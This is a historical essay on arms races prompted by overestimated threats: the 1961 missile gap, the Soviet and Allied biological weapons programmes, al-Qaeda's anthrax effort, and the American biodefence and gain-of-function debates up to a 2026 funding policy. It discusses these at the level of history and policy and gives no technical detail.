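Ellsberg recalled learning from a June 1961 estimate that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American Atlas and Titan missiles. The declassified record supports his numbers but not his account of where he got them. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the estimate of 7 June, put Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers. A reference to four missiles may be in the passages deleted from the released version or in the separate annex of code-word material, but it would have contradicted the main finding. Even in September, the intelligence agencies had not confirmed any launchers at Plesetsk. They thought there might be as few as two, with four or more also possible.

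Analysts nevertheless settled on a figure of four years later. Ellsberg probably combined the September estimate with what he learned afterwards. The figure of about forty American missiles also fits September better than June, though all of them would have been Atlases, since the first Titans entered service in April 1962. An estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers implied an American lead of between 1.6 and 4 to one, while the actual lead was about ten to one.

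The difference matters less than Ellsberg's inference that Khrushchev had deliberately passed up his only chance to disarm the United States. Ellsberg thought this all but disproved the belief that the Soviets sought world conquest as Hitler had. The agencies had a more technical explanation. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous and used supercooled fuel that crews could not store in it for long, so in about 1958 the leadership seems to have decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. It still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Meanwhile it had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. Belfield writes that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958, but it would be more accurate to say that they postponed it.

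### What the scare brought forward

Belfield's estimate of a five-year gain is much too high for ICBM development. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force to speed up Atlas, its first ICBM. Hydrogen bombs were becoming light enough for a missile to carry, and powerful enough to destroy a target even if they landed a few miles away, so the rocket could be smaller and its guidance cruder. The committee thought a missile could be ready in six to eight years. Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest national priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik. Atlas was already in flight tests when Sputnik went up, and it entered service in September 1959, so extra money after Sputnik could have saved months at most.

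Fear of Soviet rockets was one reason for the hurry to build Atlas in 1954, but that fear was earlier and vaguer than the fear of a missile gap.

The scare had more effect on Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch underwater. The Navy had been aiming to deploy it in 1963. After Sputnik, the Navy accepted a shorter range for the first version, and the first submarine armed with it went on patrol in November 1960, a little over two years early.

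Minuteman is harder to judge. It burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready in an underground silo and fire it within about a minute. The Air Force won approval to develop it in February 1958, in the middle of the panic, but research on large solid-fuel rockets had begun earlier and the missile had obvious attractions whatever the Soviets did. The plan of that month called for 600 ICBMs by fiscal year 1964, the number that the Gaither committee had wanted, and 400 of them were to be Minutemen. Dividing the planned spending from 1958 to 1964 by the number of missiles gives

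- Atlas: $2,672 million / 90 ≈ $30 million each
- Minuteman: $1,558 million / 400 ≈ $4 million each

These sums mix development with production and leave out earlier spending on Atlas, but the difference is so large that any administration would have been tempted to buy Minuteman missiles in bulk. The first ones went on alert in October 1962. Without the scare, that might have happened a year or two later.

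How much sooner the United States stockpiled missiles depends on what it would have done otherwise. Belfield chose five years because the Soviet build-up began that much later, which suggests that the United States would have waited for its rival. The United States had about 200 ICBMs at the end of 1962. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published an estimate that the Soviets had 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. If the Americans had only kept level, they would therefore have reached 200 about a year and a half later. They passed 1,000 in 1967, and the Soviets did so about two years after that. The Soviets were partly reacting to the American build-up, so if it had been smaller, both dates might have been later still. Two or three years seems a fairer guess than five for the size of the force, and much less than that for the first ICBM.

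The panic also produced new institutions. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund ambitious military research. NASA, the civilian space agency, opened that October, a month after Congress passed a law to fund education in science and languages. These were responses to Sputnik, which showed a real Soviet lead, and would probably have followed even if nobody had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

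### Why the build-up went on

Eisenhower had held spending down. Arms Control Wonk (2012) recalls his remark that the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air", which made him less popular. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he called the bomber gap a fiction and said the missile gap was showing every sign of being one too. A few weeks later Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters much the same, and the White House quickly disavowed his remarks. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

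He kept to this course after the September estimate, which had disproved only the claim that the Soviets were already ahead. Minutemen ordered in 1961 would face the Soviet force of 1964 or 1965, and the agencies thought the Soviets might add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from 1963. In a 1967 speech, summarised by the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, McNamara explained that when he took office the Soviets had few ICBMs but the industry to build many, and that he prepared for the worst because he could not be sure of their intentions. He also conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

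Politics helped to set the number of Minuteman missiles. Air Force generals wanted thousands, while some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. Kennedy had promised to close a missile gap, and he could hardly have cancelled missiles in his first year on the ground that the United States was ahead. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that McNamara privately accepted the advisers' reasoning but thought 950 was the fewest he could propose to Congress without being fiercely attacked. The final force was 1,000.

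### Soviet decisions before and after Cuba

As long as Americans believed in the missile gap, Khrushchev had some of the benefits of a large missile force without paying for one. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, ended the bluff on 21 October 1961 with a speech that Ellsberg had influenced. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used.

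Following Ellsberg, Belfield plausibly argues that Khrushchev took this as a deliberate humiliation, because it came four days after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. But the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear explosion ever, cannot have been an immediate response to the speech, although Belfield treats it as one. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, and the Soviets were already talking about a 100-megaton weapon when the agencies wrote their September estimate.

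The speech, and the imbalance behind it, probably influenced Khrushchev's decision the next spring to put missiles in Cuba. Historians usually say he wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs. The missile counts fit the second motive well. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 and plenty of shorter-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. The 40 launchers it planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled the number within range of American cities, at far less cost than new ICBMs. If American leaders had built fewer missiles, or had been less public about their lead, Khrushchev would have had less reason to take the risk, though he would still have wanted to defend Castro.

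After the Soviet Union had to withdraw its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Many historians see the crisis as a spur to the great Soviet build-up that followed. It was not the only cause, because Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and new models were in development before the crisis. By October 1972 the Soviets had more than 1,500 ICBM launchers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. American analysts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as much as they had once overestimated it, according to the CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

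## Biological weapons built for fear that others had them, 1925 to 2001

Satellites eventually let American analysts count Soviet missiles, but no equally reliable method exists for biological weapons, which spread disease organisms or the poisons they produce. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes Soviet institutes that developed vaccines and weapons side by side. A government can easily suspect a rival of running such a programme, and the rival can hardly prove that it isn't.

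### Japan and the ban of 1925

On 17 June 1925 delegates in Geneva signed a protocol that banned only the use of gas and germ weapons. It belonged to the laws of war and did not in itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

According to a popular story, the 1925 ban on germ weapons gave Japan the idea of developing them. Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who later led Japan's germ warfare organisation, Unit 731, supposedly reasoned that nations would not outlaw a weapon unless it worked. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* gives a version in which he thought that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could help Japan to expand. If the story is true, it is an unusually clear example of an attention hazard, because the ban itself drew Ishii's attention to germ weapons.

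The evidence for this story is weak. Its earliest source is uncertain, and even the standard histories of the Japanese programme, published between 1982 and 1994, appeared more than fifty years after the 1920s, too late to be good evidence of what an officer was thinking then. A letter, lecture or statement by Ishii himself would be much better evidence. The ban was also a poor reason to believe in the weapon. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Poland insisted on adding bacteriological weapons to the text, yet according to Zilinskas it still had no offensive germ programme when the Second World War began.

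Ishii had other arguments, such as the low cost of bacteria compared with conventional arms. From the spring of 1928 he toured Europe collecting research on germ warfare, and he would probably have come across the idea there anyway.

The Soviet military leadership had no rival to fear when it secretly ordered work on offensive and defensive germ warfare in 1928. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy at the time, and that no other country had such a programme. The Soviets had learned from experience what disease can do to an army. Between 1918 and 1922 their territory had 20 to 30 million cases of typhus, and about a tenth of them, two to three million, were fatal.

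### The Allied programmes and the missing German one

The other programmes of the period began later. Zilinskas gives these dates and sizes:

| Country | Start of offensive work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 1928 | With Japan's, the largest when war began |
| Japan | Before the war | Similar to the Soviet programme |
| France | Active in the 1930s | Small, and ended in 1940 |
| Britain | 1937 | Mature in the early 1940s, but never near the Soviet or Japanese size |
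| Canada | Under consideration from the late 1930s | Full-scale by the mid-1940s, in cooperation with Britain and the United States |
| United States | 1943, after a year of consideration | Joint work with Britain and Canada |
| Germany | None | At most a rudimentary defensive programme |

Historians usually explain the British, Canadian and American programmes by fear of Germany. Frederick Banting, the Canadian co-discoverer of insulin, pressed officials in Canada and Britain to prepare for germ warfare. In 1942 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, advised Roosevelt that the United States had to prepare too. As with the atomic bomb, the people giving the warnings inferred a German programme from German scientific ability. They were wrong, but Japan, with which the United States was also at war, did have a large programme.

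Germany had much better evidence of a hostile programme than the Allies ever had. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its intelligence officers questioned prisoners who had worked in Soviet military laboratories. One officer, Heinrich Kliewe, collected reports of three institutes working on germ weapons in the Moscow region and four around Leningrad. Some of the prisoners' information was wrong, but much of it was sound. Germany still built no offensive programme, so even a detailed warning with much accurate information was not enough to start one. British intelligence files also contain reports of Soviet "bacteriological bombs" from 1924, which Britain ignored for years.

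There is therefore good evidence that the Allies feared Germany and that Germany had no offensive programme. It is less clear how much later the Allies would have started their own programmes without that fear. In February 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, had publicly declared that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against any aggressor who used them first. After 1945 the Americans would have had his statement and the Japanese example as reasons to begin. Fear of Germany may have led them to start about five years earlier, though this is only a guess.

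### How the Allied work encouraged the Soviets

During the war the Soviets seem to have put more effort into protecting their soldiers and animals against natural disease than into weapons. Their offensive programme grew again in the late 1940s, and Zilinskas links this growth to what they had learned about other countries' programmes. In August 1945 the Red Army overran the headquarters of Unit 731 in Manchuria and captured some of its staff, who revealed Japanese plans to use germs against Soviet troops. Soviet leaders also learned about the joint American, British and Canadian programme, which the Allies had begun because they feared a German programme that did not exist.

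The third reason was an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime programme. Several former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who interviewed them for a 2012 history of the Soviet programme, that Rosebury's writings were the main reason the government strengthened that programme in the 1950s. Rosebury did not advocate these weapons. The full title of his 1949 book was *Peace or Pestilence: Biological Warfare and How to Avoid It*.

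This would be a clear case of a hazard warning backfiring, but the witnesses were not present when leaders decided, and they gave their accounts about half a century later. Leitenberg also found that American officials carelessly published technical reports, which the Soviets apparently obtained and copied. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme. The Soviets probably learned at least as much from American weapons work as from American warnings about it.

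### Nixon gives up germ weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The government destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

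Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, looked into the question for him and consulted Matthew Meselson, a biologist he knew from Harvard. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), which presents Nixon favorably, reports that Meselson had persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. Kissinger took his findings to the National Security Council, whose members overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need biological weapons.

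They argued on practical grounds that germ weapons were unpredictable and that a president who wanted to deter or answer an attack already had nuclear weapons. Meselson also argued that a nuclear power had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could then copy. This resembles the worry about information hazards, but it concerns weapons work itself more than talk about it.

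Nixon could therefore give up germ weapons without a Soviet promise to do the same, because the United States would be hardly less safe than before if the Soviets kept theirs. Oppenheimer's committee had used much the same reasoning against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman had no stronger weapon to fall back on if the committee was wrong. Nixon had one, and his own advisers considered germ weapons of little use.

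Nixon's decision helped produce a treaty. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971, when it began negotiating the final text with the United States. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. The two powers removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection, so neither had a reliable way to confirm or dispel its suspicions of the other.

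### The Soviet expansion of 1971

By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby plants that together could start producing thousands of tons of material within a year of an order. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Zilinskas calls the programme by far the largest in the world. It ran in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention until at least 1992.

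In *Are you really in a race?* Belfield treats this as another race begun by mistake. He argues that the Soviets cheated on the Convention at least partly because they believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too. The dates don't quite fit, because the Soviets approved the expansion about three months before anyone signed the Convention. They may already have thought that Nixon's renunciation was a sham, but they could not have been reacting to breaches of the Convention. They were right that the Americans were ahead in genetics. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the modern theory of heredity, and the state suppressed the teaching of that theory until 1964. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

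Many people in the programme seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed on the subject had heard this at KGB briefings. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American germ laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Restricted Data suggests that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating because they would have done so in their place. Soviet officers probably also misread American publications. In 1970 an American military journal led with a speculative article on future biological weapons, and in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval.

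It is much less certain that the men who made the decision believed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme had ended. The Soviet state had also been inventing stories about American germ attacks since 1949, so its public accusations are poor evidence of what its leaders thought.

The strongest competing explanation is that scientists and soldiers wanted money. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who later wrote a memoir, recalled that the old programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, needed a reason to keep it going. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious biochemist, wanted to bring Soviet biology up to date. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll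 get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former scientists agreed that he was the new programme's most influential advocate.

Ovchinnikov probably argued that the American military would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. His argument required only that an American programme was possible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the Soviet programme, said that Ovchinnikov made his case in a memorandum of 1970 or early 1971, modelled on one that a physicist had sent Stalin about nuclear weapons in 1938. The 1938 date is almost certainly wrong, since chemists discovered fission only in the last days of that year. Flerov's letter of 1942 would fit better. Pasechnik had never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and relied on what friends told him, so the details of his account may be unreliable.

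The military case for the programme also did not depend on American cheating. Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners wanted a weapon their enemies did not know about and could not defend against. Such a weapon would be worth even more if the Americans had stopped. Many of the scientists thought the programme was aimed at China, whose population the Soviets feared in a border war. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and American weapons work appears in only one, as a claim scientists made to win funding.

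### Deliberate American disinformation

The Americans may have helped to make that claim believable. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (*Restricted Data*, 2012) raises the question of how anyone could have withdrawn the story, since the Soviets were unlikely to believe a correction.

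Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the disinformation operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their book's stronger suggestion that the false reports may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that the disinformation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that there is no mention of the disinformation in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

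The omission from those papers proves little, because officials wrote them at least fifteen years after the decision. The false reports arrived while Soviet leaders were deciding, so they could have had some influence. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had strong reasons to push for the programme anyway, and Soviet intelligence searched for the supposed American programme for twenty years without finding it. Belief in American cheating probably made the expansion easier to approve and to justify to the scientists, but the evidence that it caused the expansion is weak.

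Even certainty about what the Americans were doing might not have changed Soviet policy much in later years either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government on as many as fifteen occasions to close the Soviet programme, without success. By then the programme had its own budgets, and its institutes and generals could defend it.

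### The al-Qaeda memorandum

The best direct evidence that a warning drew someone to biological weapons comes from a computer that had belonged to al-Qaeda. According to ArtsJournal (2004), the reporter Alan Cullison paid $1,100 in Afghanistan for two computers stolen from the group's central office in Kabul. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them.

On 15 April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* prints part of the message. Zawahiri wrote that despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies, he explained, kept saying how worried they were that anyone could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get. He asked Atif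 to find someone who could obtain several publications for him, including Rosebury's *Peace or Pestilence*, then fifty years old. The two men started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Zawahiri did not name the enemy officials he had in mind. One candidate is William Cohen, the American defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. A photograph of this was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Other experts gave similar warnings. Alibek, a former manager of the Soviet programme, called biological weapons "cheap, easy to make, and easy to use" in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*.

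The message is strong evidence because Zawahiri wrote it at the time, privately to a colleague, and not to impress an audience. But it can't explain al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction in general. The group had set up a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to this longstanding ambition. George Tenet, the former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. These accounts are compatible with Zawahiri's message if al-Qaeda already wanted such weapons and American warnings directed its leaders to a particular kind. Bostrom's theory predicts that warnings will have this effect on people with too many methods to choose from.

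The warnings misled al-Qaeda about how easy the work would be. Its first recruit for the programme, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain what he needed and complained about money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had also failed with anthrax in 1993, despite having far more money. The warnings may have led al-Qaeda to start its programme sooner, but the group never produced a usable weapon. Only part of this was an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which covers true information, because the claim that attracted Zawahiri, that such weapons were simple to make, was largely false for a group like his.

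The discovery of the programme's files and laboratories then convinced American officials that al-Qaeda had acted on its interest in biological weapons. In 2005 a government commission concluded that the group's biological work had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought. By then the United States was expanding its own research on dangerous germs in the name of defence.

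## Biodefence and the making of enhanced pathogens, 2001 to 2026

*Biodefence* is research and preparation meant to protect against biological attack or natural outbreaks. American spending on it began to grow in the 1990s, after defectors described the Soviet germ weapons programme and United Nations inspectors established that Iraq had stockpiled such weapons too. Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event*, about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, also alarmed President Bill Clinton, who asked experts whether such an attack could happen.

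*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published on 4 September 2001, revealed that some of this defensive work was secret and copied the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a germ arsenal. The Acronym Institute lists three projects. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small plant from off-the-shelf materials and used it to produce stand-ins for anthrax. The CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed.

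A Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, answered the same day that the anthrax work was meant to ensure that the American vaccine was effective, according to USINFO (2001). She said that the United States had always complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The anthrax strain is easier to defend under that treaty than the bomblet. The treaty allows germs in the types and quantities needed for protection, but it bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, with no similar exception for defence.

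Brugger points out in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the news came out a few weeks after the United States had rejected a protocol to strengthen enforcement of the treaty. American allies were privately dismayed. According to the Acronym Institute, they would have protested openly if not for the attacks of 11 September.

### The anthrax letters

The first anthrax letters, postmarked 18 September 2001, went to news organisations. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to senators. The powder inside killed five people and made 17 others ill. The sender wrote "Death to America" and "Allah is great", as if an Islamist group were responsible.

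Federal spending on civilian biodefence then rose quickly, from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, according to Ari Schuler, who tracked the budgets at a biosecurity centre in Baltimore. The second figure includes money that Congress had set aside for several years of vaccine and drug purchases, but even without that money the increase was more than tenfold. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found that the number of laboratories at the second-highest level of containment that were registered to handle the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

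Meanwhile the FBI had come to believe that the anthrax was from the defence programme itself. The Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, tested vaccines against the strain used in the attacks. Investigators matched unusual genetic variants in the powder to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher there. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. Investigators thought he had feared for his vaccine programme and wanted an attack to revive it.

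No court tested this conclusion. Prosecutors had no confession, and no witness placed Ivins at the mailbox in New Jersey. More than a hundred people could have had access to material from the flask, and the FBI ruled the others out by ordinary detective work. It had already pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before concluding that he was the wrong man, and the government paid him a settlement worth millions of dollars. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but could not prove it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticised the FBI's statistical methods.

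The evidence that the spores came from a laboratory doing defensive research is stronger than the evidence against Ivins personally. If the FBI was right about both his guilt and his motive, he faked a foreign attack to win support for biodefence, and that support followed. Either way, the government responded to what was probably an insider's crime by training thousands more people to handle the same organisms.

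### Studying weapons that might exist

The secret projects of 2001 were early examples of *threat characterisation*, which means studying possible weapons to prepare for them. President George W. Bush made it a formal part of national strategy in 2004, and a new Department of Homeland Security centre at Fort Detrick took up the work.

The Russian anthrax strain illustrates the case for making enhanced pathogens for defence. Russian scientists had published a claim that their strain could overcome a vaccine. The Americans asked for a sample and did not get one, so they could either trust that their own vaccine would work or make the strain and test the vaccine against it. Without such experiments, officials have to spend billions on guesses about which weapons are practical to build.

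But a defender who has tested one altered germ can always imagine others, including some that no enemy has thought of. Outsiders also have trouble telling this work from preparation for an attack, and Jervis expected the security dilemma to be worst under that condition. The treaty does not mention research, so lawyers judge it by intent, but a government that cites its own peaceful intent gives a suspicious rival no new evidence. After 2001, a government that shared the suspicions Soviet officials had voiced in the 1970s could point to real projects to support them.

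Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, concludes that threat assessment projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has identified a state or group that took up germ weapons because of the American projects.

### The ferret experiments

Bird flu gave governments a second reason to make the pathogens they feared. The H5N1 influenza virus spread through Asian poultry from 2003, and by 2011 it had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 the public learned that Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH),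 the American government's medical research agency, had funded both projects.

These viruses were *enhanced pathogens*, disease agents altered in the laboratory so that they spread more easily or do more harm. Scientists often call this work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments.

Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic. Some virologists doubted it, because the virus had circulated for years without doing so. The two men also hoped to tell people who monitor poultry which genetic changes to watch for, and to give governments a reason to keep vaccines ready. Fouchier added to the alarm when he called his virus probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make.

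In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to release the idea and withhold the data. In January 2012 the two groups and other influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted until January 2013.

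The attempt to withhold the details failed within months. Officials had no workable way to share them only with the scientists and health agencies that needed them. A World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza experts, favoured full publication. Fouchier also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and voted for publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

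The dispute then moved from whether to publish such experiments to whether to do them. Supporters, including Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that paid for much of the work, argued that the virus was already mutating in millions of birds and that it was better to learn in advance what those mutations could do. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, became the best-known critic. He doubted that the knowledge would be of much use, because a genetic change that helps one strain to spread may do nothing in another, and because poultry monitoring tests too few birds, too late, to catch a dangerous virus. He also argued that vaccine makers do not need a transmissible virus and that safer experiments can answer many of the same questions. Fouchier and his supporters replied that only a complete virus in a living animal can show whether it spreads.

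Health agencies have since used the published changes to help judge which wild strains deserve attention. This is useful, but it falls well short of predicting or preventing a pandemic.

### Two thousand deaths or none

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, the head of a biosecurity centre, published an estimate of the accident risk in the journal *mBio*. They started from American records of laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, where staff had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year. In earlier models, a worker who caught a readily spreading influenza virus had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic.

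A pandemic that infected roughly a third of the world and killed 1% of those infected would cause about 20 million deaths. With the lowest chance of spread, the expected toll is

0.002 × 0.05 × 20 million = 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate was 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. They assumed a much higher chance of spread than in their lower estimate, and a virus as deadly as H5N1 has been in confirmed human cases. That fatality rate is probably too high, because doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, which would add up to between 1% and 10% for ten laboratories working for ten years.

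Fouchier answered in the same journal in 2015. He objected that the recorded infections involved other organisms in laboratories with fewer precautions than his own. His laboratory, he wrote, kept animals in sealed cabinets and had vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine rules for its workers. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution in turn and arrived at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

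He was right that a general average may overstate the risk in an unusually careful laboratory. But his answer depends on precautions failing independently. If three precautions each fail once in a hundred times and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a million times. If a single mistake can defeat all three, they could fail together as often as once in a hundred. Such a mistake came to light in 2014, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a supposedly mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. Good containment helps little when staff don't know what they are shipping. An estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years makes far too little allowance for such mistakes, or for errors in the estimate itself.

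The other estimate has its own weakness, since its upper end is 700 times its lower end. Suppose that natural influenza pandemics kill an average of 100,000 people a year. One laboratory could conceivably make up for 2,000 expected deaths by reducing that toll by 2%, but it could not make up for 1.4 million, which is more than the whole toll. Someone who accepts the low figure can therefore reasonably support the research if they also believe that it helps with vaccines or monitoring.

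### From a pause to a ban

The accidents of 2014 led to the first real limit. In one, dozens of CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread through the air between mammals. NIH soon exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for a government committee to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal to create or use enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential. The committee met in private and reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. It allowed Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume their work.

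COVID-19 then made the subject a political issue. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at a market in Wuhan around which the early cases clustered. Others think a laboratory accident is at least as likely, because scientists in Wuhan collected and altered related bat viruses, and because China has withheld records that might settle the question. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) describe how the dispute over the virus's origin intensified the older argument over risky experiments.

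Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the next set of rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan. The viruses in those studies were only distant relatives of the one that caused COVID-19, so the studies could not have produced it, but they still raised the question of what research the United States was funding abroad. Readers can form a view on the rules without settling the origin of COVID-19. A laboratory origin would prove that an accident can kill millions. If the origin was natural, that would strengthen the case for preparing, though years of research on bat viruses had not prevented the pandemic.

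The policy of May 2024 greatly expanded the list of agents and experiments that needed review, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump, whose administration blames a laboratory leak for the pandemic, signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Lipsitch, who had long asked for stricter rules, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other scientists thought its wording was so vague that it could threaten studies that were much safer.

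The new policy was due within 120 days. Reason (2025) found in September that the deadline had passed and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as an agent that spreads more easily or defeats a vaccine, if serious harm to society could follow. The ban covers mirror organisms, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules. A single independent body will review research that might fall under the ban but probably doesn't. The policy does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves foreign institutions or people on a government list, although officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

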